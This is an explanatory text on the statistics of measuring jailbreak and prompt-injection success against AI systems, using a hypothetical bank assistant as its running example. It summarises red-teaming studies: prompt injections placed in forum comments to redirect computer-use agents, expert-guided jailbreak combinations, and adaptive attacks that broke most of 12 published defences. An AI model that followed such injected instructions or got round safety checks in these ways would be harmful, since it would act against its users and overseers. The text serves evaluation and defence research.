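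The bank's results could include a reversal of this kind. Suppose its 200 attacks were five tries at each of 40 goals. Before the defence, the 24 successes might all have been on five goals that nearly always worked. Afterwards, the 10 successes might have been one on each of ten goals. The share of successful tries fell from 12% to 5%, but the share of goals achieved at least once would have risen from 12.5% to 25%, making the new assistant more vulnerable to a fraudster with time for five tries.

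Testers also have to decide whether to count attacks that the system doesn't answer. Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of Franco's attacks, while Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%. When Franco counted every search attack, Fable 5 looked much safer, with a success rate of 5.02% against 8.52% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attacks that each model answered, the rates were nearly equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. Counting every attack is right for the bank's purposes, because an assistant that doesn't answer sends no money to fraudsters. Counting only answered attacks shows how the models behave once they engage, but each model answered a different set of attacks, so those rates don't measure quite the same thing either.

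A counting rule can be stated briefly, as in Gray Swan's public tracker, which labels its chemical-weapons benchmark "Chance of a break within one attempt". Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on that benchmark is therefore not comparable with another laboratory's best-of-100 result. It also gives little indication of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at each goal, an average single-attempt rate of 5.7% would be compatible with any ten-attempt success rate from 5.7% to about 44%.

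The choice of rule greatly changes the tracker's own figures. In its public red-teaming competition of November 2026, Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. It also reports that 1,179 of 4,508 red teamers, or 26%, achieved at least one break. Both rates are correct, and a company could choose whichever suited its argument. In these competition figures, Gray Swan counts each user message as one attempt. The chemical-weapons benchmark includes attacks that span several messages, so readers should check what "attempt" means before comparing the two.

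### Test prompts that are not harmful

Some published success rates are high because the test prompts ask for nothing forbidden. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 types of violation. Without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall, and with more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were harmless. For example, one in the adult-content category asked how the subscription model of adult websites works.

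They checked the ten political prompts against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. One prompt clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, without naming a candidate or an audience, so a model could answer "yes" and ask for details without producing anything. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks overcame OpenAI's ban on political activities.

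Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *ClearHarm*, found similar problems in other collections of test prompts, which include requests for medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions. They built a set of unambiguously harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, and found that attacks were less effective at getting harmful answers to these than to the prompts in three established benchmarks. A high success rate on an older benchmark may therefore overstate how readily a model helps with the worst requests. Removing every borderline case would still be a mistake. *ClearHarm* acknowledges that developers may legitimately draw the line in different places on subjects such as graphic violence, and a developer with a strict rule needs to test whether its model follows it.

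In a before-and-after test, harmless prompts can make a bad defence look good. Suppose 14 of the 24 attacks originally counted as successes against the bank's assistant were requests that an honest customer might make, such as asking it to pay a genuine invoice. A defence that blocked only those 14 would cut the count from 24 to 10 without stopping any harmful request, and it would make the assistant less useful to customers. People who know the bank's rules should therefore review every goal before testing starts and state what response would break which rule.

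### How a judge's mistakes can create or hide an improvement

Suppose the goals, criterion and conditions are the same in both rounds. The measured rates can still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge correctly counts some share of the real successes, which statisticians call the true positive rate, or TPR. It also wrongly counts some share of the failures, the false positive rate, or FPR. Real successes make up a share *a* of all attacks and failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, so on average the judge will report:

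expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable systems, with *a* = 0.5. The judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet its labels give attack success rates of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. It must therefore be counting 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes for the first system (0.38 + 0.08), and 90% and 30% for the second (0.45 + 0.15). A developer who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would find it the same for both systems and would wrongly conclude that their vulnerability differed by 14 percentage points.

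If the judge's error rates are the same before and after a defence, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by TPR − FPR. The judge then understates the change but, if it does better than chance, gets the direction right on average. A defence can alter the judge's error rates by changing how the system writes. Suppose 8% of attacks on the bank's assistant succeed both before and after the change. At first, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 5% of the failures, so the measured success rate is 11.8%. The new defence makes the assistant add warnings to everything it writes, including confirmations of fraudulent payments. The judge now catches only half of the successes and wrongly counts 1% of the failures, so the measured rate falls to 4.9%. In 200 attacks, the judge would count about 24 successes before the defence and about 10 after it, even though the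 true success rate had not changed.

The judge's errors can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the true rate falls from 12% to 5%, but the new assistant explains each refusal by describing the fraud in detail. If the judge still catches 90% of successes but its false positive rate rises from 1% to 8%, the measured rate will be 11.7% before the change and 12.1% after. The bank might then discard a defence that works. Using the same judge for both versions does not prevent either error, because the two versions give different kinds of answer.

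Judges can make more errors on one model than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put attack success at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking.

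Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five types of attack. The judges were often right only about half the time on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses. On answers to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Accuracy would be higher in a full test, because the sample contained only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that judges rarely get wrong. But the flagged responses matter most, because they make up the reported success rate. Schwinn and colleagues did not test defences, but they warn that some, such as those that train a model to answer unsafe requests with gibberish, may make judges even less accurate.

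Repeated tries make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful, independently each time, it has a 98% chance of making at least one such mistake in 392 tries. A perfectly safe system would then appear to fail on nearly every goal. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack that relied on mass sampling had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after they adjusted for false positives. The 83% from resampling plain requests may also be inflated, because an automated judge assessed 50 responses to each request. That figure also comes from the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, so it is a useful baseline for other results on those requests but a poor measure of how dangerous the model is.

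Adding more judges helps only partly. Franco had a panel of five models from different companies review every apparent success, and counted it if at least four agreed. Changing that threshold changes the result:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
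| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, so its rank does not depend on how strict the panel is. The order of the other two does, because Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 under the two loosest rules and stronger under the rest. The panel reviewed only responses that a first scoring program had flagged, so it could remove false positives but could not find successes that the program had missed. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges are sometimes wrong even when they agree almost unanimously.

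### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the bank's judge correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes in both rounds. The 12% measured in the first round corresponds to a true success rate of about 8%, and the 5% measured in the second corresponds to zero, because false positives alone would produce it. If the false positive rate were 3%, the true rates would be about 10% and 2%. When successful attacks are rare, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can change the conclusion.

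The error rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled by hand, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for including that uncertainty in the margin of error. In one of its examples, the judge catches 90% of positives but wrongly counts 30% of negatives as positive, and the measured rate is 30%. Even with unlimited test data, it takes about 200 human labels to narrow the 95% confidence interval to ten percentage points, which is still wider than the bank's seven-point improvement. The same number of labels can give a narrower interval if more of them go to whichever type of response contributes most to the uncertainty.

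Their correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the labelled sample as on the test. It still works if attacks succeed more often in one than in the other, which is useful when a defence has made successes rarer. It fails if the defence has changed the judge's error rates and the bank uses one set of labels for both versions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for judge error can make a comparison worse. It compared two models' accuracy on biology questions, where the first was truly better by 4.8 percentage points. Uncorrected judge scores put the first model about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. Estimating the error rates separately for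 each model removed the false certainty, but the same formula then gave intervals too wide to be useful. Another correction method correctly put the first model ahead but overstated the gap. The study used exam questions rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to attack success rates.

The bank may not need any of this for 400 transcripts, because people could read them all in a few days. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven AI judges on a public collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that none would have beaten a simple estimate from the same number of human labels. For payments, the bank can do better still by checking its ledger, which shows whether money left an account. Corrections become worthwhile in tests with tens of thousands of responses. The bank should then have people label a random sample from each version, including responses the judge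 counted as failures.

### Finding flaws and measuring rates

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to cases where people use success rates to compare systems or attacks. Many red teamers would object that their job is to find flaws, and that demanding a defined population of attacks misunderstands it. Chouldechova and colleagues largely agree, and accept that much red teaming is valuable because it turns up examples nobody expected. If a tester gets the bank's assistant to pay a stranger even once, the bank should fix the flaw without waiting to calculate a success rate. The argument applies when the bank announces a 58% reduction, because that claim compares two success rates.

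Dismissing every flawed comparison would also be too strict. Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. If the first figure was right and the classifiers did nothing, the judge must have missed about 95% of the successes in the second test, which is hard to believe. Much smaller errors could explain the bank's fall from 12% to 5%, so the bank has to measure more carefully.

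### What to log and report

Testers can seldom repair a bad comparison afterwards unless they kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. They had to run new experiments for their own study because existing logs were not detailed enough. For each try, the bank should record:

- the goal, the attack, and the tester or program that made it;
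- the system's version and settings, and the number of earlier tries at that goal;
- the full response, even if it was empty, and any action the assistant took;
- every judge's verdict, and any human label.

The full response matters when judging whether an attack succeeded, because the opening can be misleading. Franco read a sample of confirmed successes and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. Franco also kept each judge's verdict separately, so the results could be recalculated under every threshold.

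The bank should publish its results together with the goals it covered, what counted as success, the attackers' access and budget, and the counting rule. If it used an automated judge, it should give the judge's error rates for each version, with margins of error, and say whether it corrected the results. When a judge performs poorly, or its performance differs much between versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best figure. In the 40-goal example, a bank following these rules would have to report that attackers achieved five goals before the defence and ten after it.

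## How much can a single comparison prove statistically?

Even if the bank ran both versions of its assistant side by side, counted the same thing for each, and had people check every verdict, chance could still have produced some of the gap between 24 and 10.

### The margin of error

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The method behind the interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. When two rates *a* and *b* come from separate sets of *n* independent attacks, the usual approximate interval for the difference is:

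(*a* − *b*) ± 1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*]

For the bank, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so the interval for the fall runs from about 1.6 to 12.4 points. This excludes zero, which is fairly good evidence that the success rate fell. The evidence about the size of the fall is much weaker, because the interval for the 58% reduction in the bank's press release runs from about 15% to 80%.

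Relative reductions are especially misleading when the counts are small. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, compared AI coding agents with and without a supervisory layer that checks actions before they run. Unsafe responses fell from 25 of 59 to 14 of 58 for one agent, and from 2 of 59 to 1 of 60 for another. Those are reductions of 43% and 51%, but the larger one reflects a difference of one attack. A suitable interval for the second agent runs from a rise of about 6 percentage points to a fall of about 10. Dinu and Zeba don't attribute either fall to the layer, partly because some attempts timed out and the runs with and without it completed different sets of cases.

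The formula above is also unreliable when successes are rare. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the system cannot fail. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable with small counts, runs from 0% to 7.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem, which the formula relies on, because evaluations seldom have the large number of independent samples the theorem requires. For the bank's 200 attacks per version, a method based on Wilson intervals gives 1.5 to 12.7 points, so the choice of method makes little difference in that case.

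### Running the same attacks on both versions

The bank could instead have run one set of 200 attacks on both versions. Suppose the results were:

| | Worked on the new assistant | Failed on the new assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Worked on the old assistant** | 4 | 20 |
| **Failed on the old assistant** | 6 | 170 |

The totals are still 24 and 10, but the bank can now use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The test leaves out the 174 attacks that ended the same way on both versions, because they don't show which version is weaker. If the defence made no difference, each of the other 26 would be as likely to work only on the old assistant as only on the new one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6, in either direction, would then be 0.009.

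That probability is the p-value. It is not the probability that the defence is useless, which also depends on how plausible the defence was beforehand. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

Pairing helps most when the same attacks tend to succeed on both versions. In the table, pairing narrows the interval only slightly, to between 2.1 and 11.9 points. If all ten successes on the new assistant had been among the 24 on the old one, the split would have been 14 to 0, the p-value about 0.0001 and the interval 3.5 to 10.5 points. The bank therefore needs to publish the paired results as well as the totals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences between two models on the same questions, with their standard errors.

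The table also shows six attacks that worked only on the new assistant. Those successes may be luck, or the defence may have opened a new weakness. The bank should rerun those six attacks several times on both versions to find out.

### Variants of the same attack

So far, each attack has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, however, and if one variant of a template works, the others probably will too. Suppose each set of 200 attacks consists of 20 variants of each of ten templates. The correlation between results from the same template, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, determines how much information the bank has lost:

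design effect = 1 + (variants per template − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 attacks give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The unpaired interval then runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 19, so the drop from 24 successful attacks to 10 no longer shows that the defence helped.

The bank needs more templates, because writing more variants would hardly help. Ten templates with a correlation of 0.2 can provide no more information than 50 independent attacks, however many variants each template has. If the bank uses the same ten templates on both versions, it can also compare the results template by template, so that variation in template strength doesn't distort the comparison. It then has only ten differences to analyse.

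A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. Its 2,400 answers therefore gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules and found correlations near 0.9 between questions from the same rule. Its thousands of questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. Neither study concerns attacks, so the bank should estimate the correlation from its own results.

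Testers must also decide what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

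### How many attacks are enough?

A test's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the bank's true rates are 12% and 5%, reaching 80% power takes about 245 independent attacks on each version, using a two-sided 5% test, which would also detect a rise. With 200 attacks on each version, the power is about 71%. With the ten templates, it is about 21%, so the test would probably miss a defence that more than halves the success rate.

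Low power also distorts statistically significant results. If the true fall were 3 points, a test with the bank's margin would be significant only if it showed a fall of about 5.4 points or more. A company that announces only its significant results will therefore tend to overstate how well its defences work.

Much larger samples are needed when attacks rarely succeed. Showing that the success rate fell from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 attacks on each version, and showing a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670.

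Kaur used simulation to check whether well-known test sets are large enough. For each sample size and pair of harm rates, the simulation drew 8,000 pairs of random results and recorded the test's power, which is how often a one-sided test at the 5% level detected that the rate had halved. When the initial harm rate was 1%, power was 18.7% for the 400 prompts of HarmBench and 22.6% for the 520 of AdvBench. The largest of the eight sets, with 2,100 questions, reached 59.3%. When the initial rate was 8%, half of the sets had enough power.

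These figures describe sample sizes at assumed harm rates and do not rank the quality of the tests. One of the eight sets measures excessive refusal and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The simulation treated prompts as independent, so clustering among prompts would reduce power further.

### Clean results and rare attacks

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. When every attack fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of attacks.

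A rate well below that limit can still be dangerous. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success per try would probably fail all 300 attempts in a test, but has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent tries. If the bank's assistant lets a fraudster send 1,000 messages, 300 failed attacks in testing are weak evidence that it is safe.

Kaur's paper is mainly about what such clean results can prove. If a system has true harm rate *p*, the chance that it passes a test of *n* independent prompts without a failure is:

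(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Kaur uses "false-certification probability" for the chance that an unsafe system passes a test. A system with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59.4% of the time and the 313 of StrongREJECT, another test set, 73.1% of the time. These figures are not the chance that a system that has passed is unsafe.

Kaur's other criterion compares two possible harm rates, one elevated and one acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. The further it falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours the acceptable rate. If the acceptable rate is a fraction *r* of the elevated rate *p*, a clean result brings the ratio down to a target *τ* when:

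*n* ≥ ln *τ* ÷ ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]

A target of 0.1 means that the result shifts the odds tenfold towards the acceptable rate. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, which gives these sample sizes:

| What the clean result must do | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
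| Shift the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Shift the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur concludes that existing tests can support useful claims about common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a result with no harmful responses cannot shift the odds even twofold once the elevated rate is below about one in 70,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. Kaur also warns against dismissing benchmarks altogether, since 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence. Comparing the harm rates of two systems takes far more data than setting an upper limit on the rate of one.

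These conclusions assume roughly independent and representative prompts, a fixed harm rate and a fixed scoring rule. The likelihood ratio also compares only two rates, and the result depends on which two are chosen. With an elevated rate of 1%, a tenfold shift takes 458 prompts if the acceptable rate is 0.5%, but about 230 if it is close to zero.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign against the bank's assistant then shifts the odds ninefold towards "acceptable". If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, the same failure would shift the odds only 1.5-fold. A high success rate against unsafe systems therefore doesn't by itself make a team's failure informative. Kaur stresses that an expert who makes a hundred probes, each building on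 the last, has run only one trial. To learn how often a team breaks unsafe systems, testers need to test it on a system with a known weakness.

### Starting from a prior belief

A likelihood ratio measures how far a test result should shift someone's opinion, so their final opinion also depends on their initial one. Bayesian statistics makes the initial opinion explicit as a prior, which specifies how plausible each possibility was before the test. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test.

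Kaur uses this to decide how much evidence a deployment needs. The required shift in the odds equals the prior odds that the system is unsafe, multiplied by how many times worse it would be to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If unsafe deployment is 100 times worse and the prior odds are even, the evidence must shift the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 1%. With prior odds of ten to one in favour of safety, it takes 458, and with ten to one against, it takes 1,372, so people who agree about the test can still disagree about whether to deploy.

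The same applies to the bank's comparison. If the bank treats every size of effect as equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, about 1.6 to 12.4 points. Suppose instead that the effects of its past defences averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Combining that experience with the new result gives a best estimate of a 2.4-point fall, with an interval from a 0.8-point rise to a 5.6-point fall. The probability that the defence helped at all is then about 93%.

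This sceptical estimate may well be better if the past defences resembled the new one. If they were crude keyword filters and the new defence requires customers to confirm payments, the prior is too pessimistic. The bank should therefore choose its prior before seeing the results and show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors. Even priors meant to be neutral can give different limits when no attack succeeds. After 300 failed attacks, two common neutral priors give 95% upper limits of about 1.0% and 0.6% for the attack success rate.

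### What fifty cases leave open

Many attack studies are much smaller than the bank's because each attempt is expensive. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They placed prompt injections in a forum comment and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried it out and finished its user's job. They compared their attack method with three others on the same 50 cases, against three agents. The same statistics would apply to a comparison between defences.

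Against Claude Opus 4.8, the proposed method succeeded in 12 of 50 cases (24%) and the strongest rival in 6 (12%). The success rate doubled, but the 95% Wilson interval for the 24% alone runs from 14.3% to 37.4%. The paired 95% interval for the 12-point gain runs from roughly 3 to 21 points.

The new method succeeded in six cases where the rival failed, and the rival never succeeded where the new method failed. This is the most favourable paired result possible for a net gain of six cases, and it gives a p-value of 0.031. If the new method had failed in one of those six cases, the p-value would have been 0.063. With the same success rates on two separate sets of 50 cases, the confidence interval for the difference would have run from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 27.

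Results for smaller groups within the 50 cases are even less conclusive. All four attempts to disrupt a service on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends down to 40%. None of the six attempts to change permissions on Opus 4.8 succeeded, but by the same method the true rate could be as high as 46%. Xiong and colleagues warn that their smallest categories need more cases.

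The evidence for the larger effects is stronger. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the new method succeeded in 14 cases where the benchmark's fixed attack failed, and the reverse never happened. That gives a p-value of about 0.0001. Fifty cases can therefore be enough to show that an effect exists, even if its size remains very uncertain.

### Testing many defences and stopping early

Xiong and colleagues made nine such comparisons, which increased the probability that at least one would appear significant by chance. To account for this, they used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight and so on, and raises any corrected value that is lower than the previous one to match it. All nine corrected p-values were below 0.05, though the largest were 0.047.

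A bank choosing between defences has the same problem. If it tests 20 useless defences in separate experiments, each has about a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%. The bank should correct for all 20 comparisons, including those for defences it abandoned, and then test the winner again with new attacks to allow for regression to the mean.

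Checking the results as they arrive also makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the defence does nothing, and the bank calculates a p-value after every 20 attacks on each version, planning to stop as soon as one is below 0.05. Over ten checks, it has roughly a 19% chance of finding a significant difference, instead of the 5% it would have with a single check. Extending a test because the result is "nearly significant" also raises this chance.

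The bank can plan for several checks by requiring stronger evidence at each. With five evenly spaced checks, a p-value limit of about 0.016 at each one keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%. To be free to stop at any time, the bank can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a confidence sequence remains valid whenever the tester stops, whereas an ordinary interval's accuracy is guaranteed only if the sample size was fixed in advance.

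An interval that allows for stopping early is wider. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version to decide whether a model's rate of bad answers is below a limit. Its formula gives a rate measured in 200 tries a margin of about 12 percentage points, which would make the bank's 5% almost useless. Hsu and Shekhar note that such simple bounds can be too cautious, and they study tighter ones. The bank should still stop testing at once if an attack threatens real customers, but it must then analyse the data with a method that allows for stopping.

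### One comparison is one experiment

The bank's interval accounts for chance variation in the testers' attacks and the assistant's responses, but not for variation that would come from using a different team, source of attacks or version of the model. In that respect, the bank has only one experimental unit, because one team tested one change to one system. Similarly, a school that tries a new teaching method on 200 pupils has 200 test scores but is still only one school.

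The source of the attacks can affect a result far more than chance does. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreaks from a common pool of techniques, first by random combination and then with expert guidance. Of 1,000 random jailbreaks, 18 (1.8%, Wilson interval 1.1% to 2.8%) were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning they worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm. When experts guided the combinations, 231 of 500 (46%) were universal. The interval reasonably describes the rate for random jailbreaks, but it can't be used to estimate the rate for expert-guided ones.

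*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the wider population is larger because other questions could have been chosen for the set. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. A bank can use the narrower interval to claim only that these 200 attacks now work less often, but it needs the wider one for a claim about attacks of this kind.

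The model itself depends partly on chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 75 small models, from three initial training runs on each of 25 collections of training data. The three runs differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers gave all 75 models the same safety training, then repeated it from the same starting models with the examples in a different order. They tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

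When only the safety training was repeated, nearly the same prompts worked, with a correlation of 0.984 between the two models. Repeating the initial training run on the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811. The best of 91 jailbreak templates remained the best in 67% of model pairs after repeated safety training, but in only 27% after a repeated initial run. The order of the safety examples still accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often the models broke overall.

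These models had at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than commercial models have. Chang and colleagues also counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal as a break, even if it was useless to an attacker. If larger models behave similarly, the bank's strongest attacks may become weak when its supplier moves to a new model. If the defence consists of retraining, the bank has tested only one of the many models that the same training could have produced.

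The choice of judge adds uncertainty too. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small compared with ones that account for choices such as the judge and the wording of its instructions. Using several judges reduces this error, but making more attacks does not. Some of the error cancels out in a before-and-after test if the judge is equally strict with both versions of the system.

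Differences between banks can make the bank's conclusion much less certain. Suppose the defence's true effect varied between banks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. As an estimate of the average effect across banks, this bank's 7-point fall would have an interval from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of about 18. Increasing the test to 10,000 attacks on each version would narrow the interval only slightly, to between a rise of 3 and a fall of 17. If five banks each made 200 attacks on each version, the margin of error would shrink to about 5 points, with a tenth as many attacks in total as the 10,000-attack test.

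The bank can reasonably ignore variation between banks when making its own decision, but a company selling the defence to all of them can't. The bank still has to account for variation between testers and model versions, because it will face new attackers and receive new models.

### Repeating the experiment

A useful replication changes what the original test held fixed. Another team should write new attacks without seeing the old ones, and the bank should repeat the comparison on its next model version. If the defence works each time, the result is unlikely to depend on one group of testers or one release. If it works only sometimes, the differences between the tests may show where it fails.

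An organisation with several systems can introduce the defence in stages. Suppose the bank runs separate assistants in six countries and adds the defence to one each month, in random order, while testers attack all six every month. A supplier's update would probably affect all six in the same month. If the success rate in each country falls sharply only when that country gets the defence, an outside cause is unlikely. There are 720 possible orders, so six unrelated falls would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the chosen order. The six assistants share a design and a supplier, so the result may not carry over to other banks.

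Repeated baselines show how much the success rate varies when nobody changes the defence. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. With 200 independent attacks and a true success rate of 12%, most rounds should give between 7% and 17%. If four rounds on the old assistant gave 12%, 4%, 19% and 8%, something besides ordinary chance would be affecting the results, and a fall to 5% after the defence changed would not be unusual.

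*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. It draws on earlier work that also used positive controls, which are changes known to have an effect. The bank could give its testers two copies of the old assistant under different names, and a third copy with a known weakness restored. If the testers report a large difference between the identical copies, or miss the weakness, the bank should fix the test before using it to judge the defence.

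The same approach sets equivalence bounds in advance, which are the largest differences that would still count as unimportant. The bank needs such a bound to claim that its defence does not inconvenience honest customers, because a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough to show this. It might accept an increase of up to half a percentage point in failed payments, and then require the whole confidence interval to lie below that limit.

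## Does stopping known attacks mean stopping an attacker who adapts?

If the bank replays 200 attacks on both versions of its assistant, it learns only how well those 200 work. A fraudster whose attack fails will try a different one. Security researchers therefore distinguish static attacks, which stay the same whatever the defence does, from adaptive attacks, which someone develops against a particular defence by studying its design or responses. An adaptive attacker's success depends partly on the attack budget, meaning the attempts, time, money or computing power available.

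### Why old attacks flatter a new defence

The bank's testers found their 24 successful attacks by probing the old assistant, noticing which wordings worked and refining those. Because these attacks were tailored to the old assistant, a new model version or reworded instructions may stop many of them without making the assistant any harder to attack.

Rerunning the attacks on the old assistant corrects for regression to the mean by showing which ones succeeded by luck, but the others still fit the old assistant better than the new one. The bank could estimate the effect of this mismatch with a dummy defence. It would reword the assistant's instructions without adding any protection, then replay the 24 attacks. If all 24 still work on the old assistant but only 12 work on the reworded one, even a useless change can stop half of them. A fall from 24 to 10 would then be weak evidence that the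 real defence works.

Static tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and a defence that fails against well-known attacks does not need a harder test. The fall from 86% to 4.4% that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's classifiers came from a static test. It is good evidence that the classifiers stop attacks like those tested, but it does not show how often attackers would succeed if they developed their attacks against the classifiers.

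To find that out, testers have to start afresh on each version. The bank could assign them at random to the old or the new assistant and give both groups:

- the same 40 goals, with the same pay for achieving them;
- the same number of attempts and the same number of days;
- the full design of the version they are attacking.

The bank would then compare how many goals each group achieved. Whenever an attack works, the bank should run it several more times, so that one lucky response does not count as a break. The testers must know about the defence to adapt to it, so the bank cannot hide from them which version they face, a protection that a static test can have. The bank can still hide the version from the judge.

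### Twelve defences under fresh attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

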